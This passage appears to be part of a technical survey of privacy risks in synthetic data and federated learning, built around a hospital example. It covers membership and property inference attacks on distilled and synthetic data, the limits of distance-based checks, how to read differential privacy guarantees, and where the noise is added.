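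Zhao and Zhang (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* They gave 500 CIFAR-10 images deliberately wrong labels to represent the most vulnerable records, since a model can only learn a wrong label by memorising it. For each method they trained 32 models. The other 49,500 images went into the data for all 32, and each of the 500 went into the data for 16. They then ran LiRA and measured how many of the 500 it correctly identified as members while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. Random guessing would identify 0.1%.

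They tested four ways of replacing the training set. Coreset selection keeps a subset of the real images. Dataset distillation optimises artificial images. In data-free distillation, a "teacher" model is trained on the private data, a generator makes images that the teacher responds to much as it does to that data, and a "student" model is trained to match the teacher's outputs on them. The last method fine-tunes a public image generator on the private data and trains on its output.

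| Training method | Test accuracy | Vulnerable images identified | Training time (ordinary = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Coreset selection | 92.57% | 72.94% | 2.9 |
| Data-free distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned image generator | 82.64% | 12.65% | 385.4 |
| Dataset distillation (MTT) from public images | 80.42% | 0.18% | 39.7 |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% | 1.9 |
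| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 83.26% | 0.40% | 0.4 |

Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the four methods offers a better trade-off than DP-SGD. MTT, a distillation method, came closest when it started from public images. It leaked slightly less than DP-SGD at its medium setting, but it was three points less accurate, took about a hundred times as long, and had no privacy guarantee.

As in Dong and colleagues' experiments, the starting images mattered most. With distribution matching, the attack identified 89% of the vulnerable images that had been used as starting images and 0.16% of those that had not. Starting from noise removed most of the leakage but cut accuracy from 84% to 73%.

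MTT adjusts its synthetic images so that training on them changes a model's weights in the same way as training on the real data. When MTT started from private images, LiRA identified only 1.51% of the vulnerable ones, yet the distilled images looked almost exactly like the private photographs. Zhao and Zhang think LiRA misses the others because MTT's changes act as an unusual kind of distortion, and the model memorises the distorted copies while treating the originals like any other image. In their experiment the attacker saw only the final model, but a server that receives the distilled set from our hospital could look at the images themselves.

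Data-free distillation failed in the opposite way. One of its synthetic images had a structural similarity of only 0.17 to a private image, and no person would have connected the two. But the teacher model's outputs for them had a correlation of almost 0.999, so the synthetic image passed on to the student what the teacher had memorized about the private image, including its wrong label.

### An attack on the distilled set itself

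In *Turning Black Box into White Box*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a three-stage Information Revelation Attack. The attacker has only what a recipient of distilled data would have, which is the synthetic set and similar public data.

1. The attacker trains a model on the synthetic set and records how its error falls over time. Each combination of distillation method and network architecture leaves a recognisable curve. A classifier trained on thousands of such curves picked the right one of 20 combinations more than 75% of the time in most tests.
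2. The attacker trains a local model with that architecture, which ends up similar to the victim's own. Since the attacker can see every layer of this copy, a second classifier uses all the layers' outputs to decide whether a given image was in the real dataset.
3. The attacker trains an image generator on the public data, and uses the local copy to steer it towards images like those in the private dataset.

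On CIFAR-10, with one of the newer distillation methods and 1,000 synthetic images per class, the attack's second stage identified 74.8% of members of the training set at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Distilled sets that trained better models generally leaked more. Chen and colleagues attributed this to recent methods encoding the victim model's training path in the data.

These figures probably overstate the danger. The attacker is not supposed to have any real data, but Chen and colleagues distilled from 80% of the original training images and used the other 20% as examples of members to train the membership classifier, an advantage few outsiders would have. If the examples of non-members came from the public collection, the classifier may also have partly learned to tell the two collections apart. In the third stage, an image counts as recovered if the victim's model assigns it to the intended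 class, as it did for about 94% of images in the best cases. A generic picture of a horse would pass that test. Melis and colleagues made the same objection to the GAN attack. The evidence that the distilled data reveal the model's architecture is stronger, though the architecture by itself reveals little about patients.

### Sharing only predictions

Some methods send even less than synthetic data. In federated distillation, all clients hold the same public dataset. Each trains a model on its private records, runs the public examples through it, and sends the server only the predictions, not weights, gradients or synthetic records. The server combines the predictions, and the clients train on the result.

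*Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) demonstrates an attack by the server on three such systems. A model trained mostly on cats and trucks gives those classes a little extra probability even when the image shows a horse. The server therefore averages a client's predictions over public examples drawn evenly from every class to estimate the mix of classes in the client's private data. With ten clients whose shares of CIFAR-10 differed sharply, the estimate's largest error for any class averaged 14 to 18 percentage points, compared with 57 for a random guess. In our hospital example, the server would be estimating what share of the hospital's patients have the disease.

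To test whether a record was in a client's training data, the server adds the record to the public dataset. Shi and colleagues still call this server honest-but-curious, because choosing the public examples is part of its job. The server then trains 32 imitations of the client's model on the client's predictions for other examples. The imitations were not trained on the private data, so if the client's model is much more confident about the record than they are, it was probably trained on that record. On CIFAR-10, this identified up to 35.76% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a table of shopping records, it never identified more than 6%. All these results come from the first round, so limiting the exchange to one round would not have prevented them.

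When clients trained with DP-SGD, the membership attack weakened quickly, even at privacy budgets too loose to give a meaningful guarantee. At an ε of 231, the attack found 1.29% of members, barely above chance, but the models' accuracy had fallen from 59% to 21%. The estimate of the class mix also got worse, but it was still about four times closer to the truth than a random guess.

### Distance to the nearest real record

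Companies and researchers often check synthetic data by measuring how close it comes to the real records. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review from the synthetic-data company Gretel, describes the usual measure, distance to closest record. The checker computes the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one, then reports the median or fifth percentile of those distances. A better version sets some real records aside before training and calculates the share of synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to any record set aside. Steier and colleagues take a share of 50% or less as a sign that the data gives an attacker no hint of who was in the training set.

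The check catches a generator that copies its training data wholesale, but a generator can easily pass it and still expose someone. Suppose our hospital releases 2,000 synthetic records, and exactly 1,000 of them lie closer to a training record than to a held-out one. The share is a perfect 50%, yet one of those 1,000 could be a real patient's record with the age changed by a year.

A synthetic record can also reveal that someone was in the data without closely resembling their record. If the hospital has one 97-year-old transplant patient, a synthetic 93-year-old transplant patient with another postcode may be far from her record and still be very unlikely to appear unless she was in the data. InstaHide's encodings were far from the originals pixel by pixel, and so was the image that carried information memorized by the teacher model in Zhao and Zhang's test. Privacy depends on whether the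 output would have been different without the patient, which distance does not measure. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung cite several studies in which synthetic data passed similarity checks but membership attacks still succeeded, with rare records at greatest risk.

Steier and colleagues prefer simulated attacks, which they consider more direct. But when an attacker has only the synthetic data, the usual simulated attack predicts membership from the distance to the nearest synthetic record, so it has many of the same blind spots.

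### How often anyone checks

Zhao and colleagues ran a keyword search over about 18,200 papers accepted at the conferences ICML, NeurIPS and ACL in 2024 and 2025 to find out how researchers support their privacy claims. They looked for papers that use synthetic data, then for privacy language, then for any mention of a formal guarantee or an attack-based test. Among the ICML 2025 papers that use synthetic data, only a small minority used privacy language and mentioned either kind of check.

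The search is crude because it counts any paper that mentions "GDPR" or "personal data" in passing as using privacy language. Nearly all NeurIPS papers meet that test, since the conference requires an ethics statement. The search errs in the other direction too, counting any use of the word "epsilon" as a formal guarantee, whatever the paper uses it for. The audit is therefore better evidence that checks are rare than that hundreds of papers rest a privacy claim on synthetic data alone. Commercial products look similar. Zhao and colleagues reviewed seven tools and credited one with a DP guarantee that a buyer can quantify. Another leaves DP off by default.

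A hospital manager might object that synthetic records are safer to send than real ones, and that demanding proof will push people back to sharing the originals or sharing nothing. Zhao and colleagues accept the first point. They do not object to using synthetic data to reduce exposure, as long as nobody presents it as evidence of privacy. Anyone who does should name the attacker, say which risks the claim leaves out, and offer evidence, such as a DP guarantee with its ε or the results of an attack.

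A DP guarantee is stronger evidence of privacy than resistance to a known attack. MTT's distilled images withstood a state-of-the-art membership attack even though the private photographs were visible in them. A DP guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided the software implements it correctly, which auditors have to test separately.

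## What a differential privacy guarantee proves about single records

A DP guarantee can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet because its definition does not depend on any particular attack. The DP inequality holds for every set S of possible outputs, and any attack that ends in a yes or a no corresponds to one such set, the synthetic datasets that make the attacker answer yes. The inequality also holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. If our hospital releases DP synthetic data, the limit therefore applies even to an attacker who has the other 1,999 records, knows the exact procedure and has unlimited computing power.

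Post-processing extends the limit to everything that happens to the data afterwards. Suppose a recipient trains a model on the synthetic data, and write g for the training procedure. The model falls in some set T exactly when the synthetic data fall in $g^{-1}(T)$, the set of datasets from which g produces such a model. That is just another set of outputs, so

$$\Pr[g(M(D))\in T]=\Pr[M(D)\in g^{-1}(T)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in g^{-1}(T)]+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(M(D'))\in T]+\delta$$

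If g makes random choices, the inequality holds for every outcome of those choices, and therefore on average. The hospital does not need to know how many models the recipients will train or what other data they will add. Synthetic data made without noise has no such guarantee. If the teacher model in Zhao and Zhang's experiment had been trained with DP, the same limit would have applied to the student model that inherited its memorised label.

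### How much noise one release needs

FedKT-CSD, the image method of Hoefler and colleagues, provides such a guarantee without training on private data. Suppose our ten hospitals use it on their 20,000 scans, one per patient, and 30% of the patients at every hospital have the disease. As before, for each class, each hospital sends the number of scans, the sum m of their clipped 128-number vectors and the sum M of the vectors' outer products. The server adds Gaussian noise to the combined sums.

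Hoefler and colleagues choose the clipping length R without looking at the scans, because a threshold taken from the longest private vector would reveal something about one patient. The encoder's designers intended the 128 numbers in each vector to behave like independent standard normal draws, which would give a typical vector a length of about √128, or 11.3. Hoefler and colleagues suggest setting R to three times that, about 34, which leaves nearly every vector unchanged.

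The noise introduces two errors when the server turns the noisy sums into a mean and a covariance matrix for each class. Squaring a noisy mean makes the covariance too small, so the server adds back a known correction. The noise can also make the variance negative in some directions, which is impossible, so the server raises those variances to a tiny positive number. Both corrections use only the noisy sums and the public counts, so they are post-processing.

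The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most one patient can change a total. Hoefler and colleagues define neighbours as datasets that differ by replacing one scan with another of the same class. This replacement changes the sum m by $\bar z' - \bar z$, the difference between the two clipped vectors. Each vector has length at most R, so the change has length at most 2R, about 68, reached when both vectors have length R and point in opposite directions. For M, each outer product has size at most R², so the change is at most 2R², about 2,300. Each scan affects only its own class's totals, so a hundred classes use no more of the privacy budget than two.

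Hoefler and colleagues divide the budget equally between the two totals. With ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, each gets ε′ = 5 and δ′ = 0.000005, and the two add up to the full amount. For each total, they use the smallest noise level σ that satisfies

$$\Phi(a)-e^{\varepsilon'}\,\Phi(a-\mu)\le\delta',\qquad \mu=\frac{\Delta}{\sigma},\quad a=\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon'}{\mu}$$

where Δ is the sensitivity and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The answer is σ ≈ 0.92Δ, or noise with a standard deviation of about 62 on each number in m and about 2,100 on each entry of M.

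This condition is exact, unlike the formula in many textbooks, $\sigma=\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) found that the classical versions of the Gaussian mechanism don't provide the promised guarantee when ε is large. For a single release at ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the textbook formula gives too little noise, so the true δ is about 0.000023, more than twice the stated value. At ε′ = 5, it gives about 8% more noise than necessary.

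The noise hides an individual scan but has little effect on the statistics of a large group. Without noise, a hospital with one scan in a class would send that scan's vector as its m. The numbers in that vector are typically around 1, so noise of 62 hides them. With 6,000 affected patients across the ten hospitals, the server divides the same noise by 6,000, leaving an error of about 0.01 in each number of the mean and 0.35 in each entry of the second-moment matrix. If our hospital ran the method alone on its 600 affected patients, the errors would be ten times as large.

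### Training a generator with noisy gradients

A more common way to make DP synthetic data is to train a generator with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the clipped gradients of a random batch of records at every step. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the approximate cost of T steps as

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

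where q is the chance that a given record enters a batch. FedKT-CSD uses each scan once, but a generator may use it in a hundred passes over the data. Each use consumes some of the budget, so the noise per step has to rise as training gets longer.

Small datasets make this harder. With the same batch size, noise and number of passes, ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. Training a generator on our hospital's 2,000 records would therefore require an ε about 3.2 times as large as training it on all ten hospitals' 20,000. The noise also affects every trainable parameter of the generator, and there may be millions of them, while m has only 128 numbers and M has 16,384. But the generator can learn far more complicated shapes than one Gaussian cloud per class.

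In *SGDE* (Lomurno, Archetti and colleagues, 2021), each client trains one generator per class this way and sends the generators to a server, which shares them with the other clients. Because the client adds the noise during training, the guarantee holds against the server too. However, *SGDE* overstates this guarantee when it describes the resulting data as free of sensitive information, since a finite ε limits but does not eliminate what the data reveal about a patient.

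### How reliably an attacker can recognise a patient

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Take S to be the set of outputs that make the attacker answer "yes, she was in the data". If D includes the patient, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real members whom the attacker identifies. If D′ does not include her, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the DP inequality gives

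$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

When δ is zero, the ratio of the two rates cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$. *On Choosing the $\mu$ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) calls this ratio the attacker's multiplicative advantage. Applying the definition to the "no" answers, with the two datasets swapped, gives another ceiling:

$$\text{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\text{FPR})$$

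Both limits always hold, so the lower one applies. The table applies them to an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of outsiders as members, with δ = 0.00001. An attacker who ignored the data and labeled 1% of people as members at random would identify 1% of members.

| ε | Most members an attacker can identify, from ε and δ alone | The same, for a single Gaussian release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
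| 3 | 20.1% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 99.996% | 37.2% |

At ε = 10, the default in FedKT-CSD, the first inequality gives a ceiling of about 22,000%, which is no limit. The second lowers it to 99.996%. A DP guarantee at ε = 10 alone therefore provides almost no information about how well a dataset resists membership inference at this error rate.

The last column is much lower because it takes the shape of the noise into account. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) reduces the attacker's problem to a single draw from one of two normal distributions. The draw comes from a standard normal distribution without the patient's record, and from the same distribution shifted by μ = Δ/σ with it, where Δ is the sensitivity and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The attacker's best strategy is to guess that her record was included whenever the draw exceeds some threshold. A threshold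 of 2.326 gives a false positive rate of 1%, and the attacker then detects her record with probability Φ(μ − 2.326).

Dong, Roth and Su also show that the left side of the condition Hoefler and colleagues use to set their noise is the exact δ for any given μ and ε. For μ = 2 and ε = 10, a is −4 and the left side is Φ(−4) − e¹⁰Φ(−6), or 0.0000317 − 0.0000217, which is almost exactly 0.00001. A single Gaussian release at ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001 therefore has μ = 2, and the attacker identifies at most Φ(−0.326), or 37.2%, of members. The conversion tables in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) give the same figures, μ = 2.00 and 0.3721.

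The pair (10, 0.00001) gives a much looser ceiling because it is only one of infinitely many guarantees that the same noise satisfies. The noise also satisfies DP with ε = 2.65 and δ = 0.23. That δ is too large to advertise, but this pair gives the tightest ceiling on the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is 1%. The ceiling is e^2.65 × 1% + 23%, which is the same 37.2%.

A hospital can use the lower figure only if it knows how the noise was generated. Gomez and colleagues prove that some mechanisms meet a given ε and δ but no finite μ, including some that occasionally fail completely. They propose that researchers report μ whenever it describes the mechanism well, partly because ε values are comparable only at the same δ. For example, Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ protects better than Gaussian noise at ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

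FedKT-CSD makes two releases, each with μ ≈ 1.09. Their noise is independent, so the combined μ is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.54, and the ceiling on the share of patients an attacker can identify falls to 22%. Even this overstates the risk, because no swap of scans can move both totals by their full sensitivities. Swapping a vector of length R for its opposite moves m the furthest but leaves M unchanged, because the two vectors have the same outer product. If the encoder's vectors behave as its designers intended, swapping one typical scan for another gives a μ of only about 0.27, and the attacker identifies about 2% of such patients. An unusual scan, with a vector near the clipping length, has less protection.

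A ceiling of 37% is still high. An attacker who reached it would correctly name 744 of our hospital's 2,000 patients and wrongly name 20 of the 2,000 outsiders, so almost everyone on the list would be a patient. Dong, Roth and Su describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically non-private. By their scale, a release at ε = 10 and μ = 2 gives weak protection against membership inference. They also prove that μ grows in proportion to the number of records, so protection is weaker if the protected unit is a scan and a patient has several. For a patient with two scans, μ rises from 2 to 4 and the ceiling from 37% to 95%.

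### Guessing the contents of a record

Noise too weak to hide membership may still prevent reconstruction, because membership is a yes-or-no question and a scan or full medical record contains far more information. The standard analysis assumes an attacker who knows every record except one and has some idea of what the missing one might contain. If κ is the attacker's best chance of guessing that record without seeing the output, then under DP with δ = 0, the chance after seeing the output is at most $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$.

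If a dummy record replaces the target's record in the dataset, the output contains nothing about the target, so no attack on it can succeed more often than κ. Restoring the real record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so the attacker's chance of success can rise by at most that factor. If the attacker starts with one chance in a million, the bound is 20 in a million at ε = 3 and about 2% at ε = 10. With a starting chance of one in 10,000, the bound at ε = 10 is 220% and therefore useless.

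The exact Gaussian curve also applies here. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ceiling on membership inference also holds for reconstruction, attribute inference and singling out one person in the data, with the attacker's initial chance of success in place of the false-positive rate. The table gives that ceiling for a single Gaussian release with δ = 0.00001.

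| Chance of guessing correctly without the output | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 61% | 76% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 29% | 76% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 4.3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0004% | 0.003% | 0.3% |

An example from Hayes and colleagues illustrates the third row. If a private photograph shows a car with a four-digit number plate, an attacker with no other information has one chance in 10,000 of guessing the number. A release at ε = 10 raises that chance to at most 4.3%.

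The argument for accepting a larger ε is that sometimes the contents of records need protection but membership does not. Hayes and colleagues point out that people's membership of a social network is usually public, while their photographs are not. A general hospital might likewise decide that being its patient is not very sensitive and add only enough noise to protect the scans. A clinic that treats one stigmatised disease could not do this, because membership reveals the diagnosis.

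A larger ε also does not protect a field with only a few possible values. At our hospital, someone who always guesses "no disease" is right 70% of the time. The guarantee limits the accuracy of guessing a patient's diagnosis to 79% at ε = 1, 89% at ε = 3, and 99% at ε = 10. These limits apply only if the guarantee covers the diagnosis. In FedKT-CSD it would not, because the diagnosis would be the class label.

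Hayes and colleagues also tested how close real attacks come to the limit. Their attacker sees every noisy gradient from DP-SGD training and has a shortlist of ten candidate images, one of which is the target. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records, computes the gradient each candidate would have produced, and picks the candidate whose gradient best matches what remains. On CIFAR-10 this attack succeeded almost as often as the theory allows. An attacker with the gradients but no shortlist did much worse, and needed an ε above 100 to succeed even on simple handwritten digits.

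The same experiments show that ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 100 and varied the share of records in each batch, adjusting the noise to keep ε at 4. With 1% of the records in each batch, the upper bound on the success rate of the attacker with ten candidates was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. With 99%, the bound was 35% and the attack succeeded 32% of the time.

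Kulynych and colleagues measured how much ignoring such details overstates the risk for the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has an ε of 10.6. The standard conversion from ε gives an upper bound of more than 99 percentage points on how much an attribute-inference attack can gain over its baseline. A better method lowers the bound to 73 points, and theirs lowers it to 52. They estimate that an organisation with a fixed risk target could add about 20% less noise by calibrating it with their bound.

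All these ceilings depend on how much the attacker already knows, which the hospital can only estimate. A medical scan has an enormous number of possible contents, but the second row of the table applies to an attacker who has narrowed the choice to ten scans. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) replaces part of the guesswork with measurement. It uses sample records from the same population to estimate their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and combines this with the noise in every DP-SGD run on the data. This helps against an attacker who knows only the population, but it cannot measure what an employer or a relative already knows about one patient.

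### Where the noise enters

A DP guarantee protects records only from people who see just the noised output. In FedKT-CSD, it does not protect them from the server, which has the exact totals and adds the noise itself. Hoefler and colleagues' introduction says that clients protect their statistics with DP before sending them, but their algorithm does not do this, and their appendix states that the method relies on trusting the server to apply the noise.

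This arrangement is central DP, in which one trusted party sees the exact figures and adds the noise once. It doesn't require secure aggregation. *End to End Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation* (Pentyala, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers of a US–UK competition on privacy technology brought together real financial data from BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank and SWIFT and disclosed them to the company MOSTLY AI, which generated the synthetic version. FedKT-CSD's server receives much less, only the totals for each class. Central noise also protects well against other hospitals. If the other nine subtract their own sums from a noisy total, all of the noise remains to hide each of our patients.

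A hospital that does not trust the server can add the full amount of noise itself before sending anything. If ten hospitals each do this, the total is about 3.2 times as noisy as under central DP, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of contributions. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that, with 100 clients, their method has a signal-to-noise ratio about ten times that of FedPFT, a similar method in which each client adds its own noise.

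In the strictest version, local DP, each person adds noise to their own data. The error in a count then grows with the square root of the number of people, which is about 141 for 20,000 patients. Under central DP, the error stays constant as the number of people grows. Capano and colleagues cite a Google system that collected usage statistics under local DP and could not detect a signal common to a million users despite billions of reports.

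Distributed noise is meant to combine the accuracy of central DP with protection against the server. Each of the ten hospitals adds a tenth of the required variance, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum, which contains the full amount of noise. Capano and colleagues find that this is the most common approach in the systems they reviewed, because each participant only has to draw random numbers. Hoefler and colleagues leave it for future work.

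When each of ten hospitals adds a tenth of the noise, each knows its own share and can reveal it to the server. Suppose the total noise gives μ = 2. If five of the other hospitals give the server their data and their noise, only half the noise variance still protects our patients. μ then rises to 2.8, and the maximum chance of identifying one of our patients at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 37% to 69%. If all nine do so, μ rises to 6.3 and the guarantee provides almost no protection. The hospitals can guard against this by each adding more than a tenth of the noise, though this reduces accuracy.

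| Who adds the noise | Who can see exact figures | Noise in the total for ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The server, after summing | The server | 1 |
| Each hospital, the full amount | Nobody outside the hospital | 3.2 |
| Each hospital, a tenth of the variance | Nobody, if secure aggregation works; colluding hospitals can remove their own noise | 1 |
| Several servers jointly, on secret shares | Nobody, unless too many of the servers collude | 1 |

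The last row describes *CaPS* (Pentyala, Pereira and De Cock, 2024), a system for tables of records. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several servers calculate with numbers that none of them can read. Our hospital could split its count of 600 cases into 4,187 and −3,587 and send one part to each of two servers. Each part looks random, but the servers can add up the parts from all ten hospitals without learning any hospital's count.

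CaPS uses this to build synthetic data from count tables, such as the number of patients by age group and diagnosis. The servers select a table that the current synthetic data reproduce badly, then add noise to its real counts while these are still split into shares. Only the noisy counts become readable. One server then uses them to improve the synthetic data, which is post-processing. The servers also generate the noise in shares, so none of them can subtract it. In Pentyala and colleagues' tests, the synthetic data were as good as under central DP. However, CaPS takes longer to compute and needs independent servers, for example three of which at most one is dishonest.

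The later work by Pentyala and Sitaraman applies the same technique to the trial and error that good synthetic data usually requires. The servers try different settings, compare each result with the real records, and publish only a final dataset that meets the hospitals' quality thresholds. Pentyala and colleagues understate the privacy loss by counting only the ε of one run, on the grounds that the earlier attempts never leave the protocol. The published dataset reflects the choice of settings, which depends on exact comparisons with real records. If removing one patient changes the choice to settings that produce visibly different data, an attacker can detect the change however small the ε of the final run is. To keep the guarantee, the servers would have to make the choice itself differentially private and include its ε in the total.

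## What still leaks about a client's whole dataset

The limits on membership inference and reconstruction apply to one patient at a time. Our hospital also wants to keep its number of cases private, but the noise that hides one patient barely changes that number.

Suppose the hospital publishes the count of 600 under DP at ε = 1. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the Laplace mechanism, the standard way to release a count, adds random noise with a scale of 1/ε = 1. The noise exceeds 3 in either direction with probability e⁻³, or 5%, so the published figure lies between 597 and 603 about 95% of the time. Anyone who knows that the hospital has 2,000 patients then learns the 30% share to within 0.15 percentage points. Larger datasets give even more precise shares. For a million patients at the same ε, the course notes *Lecture 3* show that the published share is within 0.003 percentage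 points of the truth 95% of the time.

DP noise is designed to hide the difference between 600 cases and 599, but an insurer wants to tell 600 from 200. In the property inference game that Salem and colleagues formalised, the attacker might have to decide whether 10% of the patients (200) or 30% (600) have the disease. An attacker who answers 30% whenever the published count exceeds 400 is right 93% of the time, even at ε = 0.01. If an attacker used the same count to tell whether a particular patient is in the dataset, with a false-positive rate of 1%, they would identify at most 1.01% of members.

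Adding noise to each record instead of the total helps only a little, because noise with a mean of zero cancels out in an average. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) uses this example to show why ordinary DP mechanisms leave a mean exposed. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) adds that the estimate gets closer to the true mean as the number of records grows. Suppose each patient reports their own diagnosis at ε = 1, giving the true answer 73% of the time and the false one otherwise. A single answer is unreliable, but the insurer knows the error rate and can correct for it when estimating the share of patients with the diagnosis. That estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points for 2,000 patients and 0.7 for 20,000.

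### Why useful synthetic data reveals the share

A recipient who trains a diagnostic model needs the synthetic patients to resemble the real ones as a group. Suppose a symptom is three times as common among patients with the disease as among the others. If 30% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 56% chance of having the disease. If only 10% of the synthetic patients have the disease, a model trained on them will put that chance at 25%.

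Balch, Potluru and colleagues (2024) state in *Six Levels of Privacy*, a J.P. Morgan framework, that preventing property inference necessarily makes synthetic data less faithful. They cite *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, which proves how much distortion any mechanism needs for a given level of protection. For example, if the share of records with some attribute is 20 points off in the released data, anyone who estimates the real share from that data will also be 20 points off. According to Balch and colleagues, even a simulator that never trained on real records may expose such facts if its designers calibrated it to real statistics. An uncalibrated simulator avoids the problem, but its output is mainly useful for testing software and exploring what-if scenarios.

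The share of each class is a partial exception. In FedKT-CSD, the server can draw as many images per class as it likes, so it could publish a set in which half the scans show the disease. Recipients who know the rate among their own patients can correct for this. But balancing the classes hides only how common the disease is. If 80% of the affected patients are women, and this shows in their scans, that percentage affects the mean and spread that the method is designed to reproduce.

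### Groups of records

DP does guarantee something about groups, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. Take two datasets, $D_0$ and $D_k$, that differ in k records. Changing one record at a time turns the first into the second through a chain of neighbours, and the DP inequality applies at every step. With δ = 0,

$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\le\dots\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]$$

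A group of k records therefore has a guarantee of kε, and a nonzero δ grows to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^{(k−1)ε}).

At ε = 1, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% can detect a family of three in the data at most 20% of the time. For a family of five, the limit is 99%. With a δ of 0.00001, the accumulated δ passes 1 at thirteen records, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Changing our hospital's share from 30% to 10% would change 400 records. The factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ in the bound for $k$ records has 174 digits for that change and 869 for all 2,000 records. Since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee sets no limit on what an attacker can learn about the hospital as a whole.

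The noisy count leaks information about the whole dataset, though the empty bound alone does not prove this. The bound has to weaken in this way for the output to be useful, because if replacing all 2,000 patients made little difference to the output, nobody could learn much from it.

### The cost of hiding a whole client

Client-level DP protects the hospital's figure of 600 directly, because neighbouring collections differ by all of one client's data. One hospital can now change a count by up to 2,000, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,800. If the hospital released its own count with this much noise, the result would be negative more than a third of the time.

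The noise matters less when many clients contribute to the same total. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the share of affected patients across all clients, assuming that each client has 2,000 patients and that the total number of patients is public.

| Number of clients | One trusted party adds noise to the sum | Each client adds its own noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 141 |
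| 10 | 14 | 45 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 1.4 |

The noise on the sum is negligible with 10,000 clients, but with our ten hospitals it turns a share of 30% into 30% plus or minus 14 percentage points. The calculation also needs a cap on each client's contribution, so a hospital with 5,000 patients would have to leave out 3,000 of them or scale its figures down.

These errors are for a single count, and synthetic data requires many more numbers. In FedKT-CSD at ε = 10, hiding one scan requires noise of about 62 on each of the 128 numbers in a class's sum. Hiding a hospital whose 2,000 scans could all be in one class requires about 62,000. Dividing by the 6,000 affected patients leaves an error of about 10 in numbers that are typically around 1. Melis and colleagues had the same difficulty with model updates, and their model failed to converge under client-level DP with up to 30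 participants.

Client-level DP also hides whether a client took part at all, which could be sensitive if the project concerns one disease. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tests for participation when several parties train a common encoder and each keeps its own final layer. The attacker feeds the encoder several samples from the target party and checks how strongly the vectors it returns depend on one another. The attack can succeed even if none of those samples were in the training data, although it works better if they were. Record-level DP gives only a weak guarantee here, because a party's influence comes from all its records together.

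Client-level DP does not hide what clients have in common, even when there are enough of them to give accurate results despite the noise. If all the hospitals serve similar towns, an accurate pooled share of 30% is a good estimate of our hospital's share.

### Counting what a generator produces

*Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented the first property inference attack on generative models. The attacker collects samples from the generator, uses a classifier to label which ones have the property, and takes their proportion as an estimate for the training data. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for the share of men in a set of celebrity photographs, 2.9 for an income property in US census data, and 9.7 for the share of young people in another set of faces. The attack worked well even when the attacker knew nothing about the training data.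 Someone who receives a synthetic dataset already has the samples, and doesn't need a classifier if the dataset is a table with a diagnosis column.

Zhou and colleagues also used the estimated proportions to adjust an existing membership attack for how common each person's attributes were in the training data. This raised the attack's AUC on the celebrity photographs from 0.52 to 0.61. The attack is still weak, but the improvement shows that facts about the whole dataset can help an attacker target one person.

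Language models make the task harder, because a text may indicate a patient's sex only by mentioning a gynaecologist. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned three models on conversations between patients and doctors. Each training set had 6,500 conversations, and women made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients. Some models learned to reproduce whole conversations and others only the doctor's answers.

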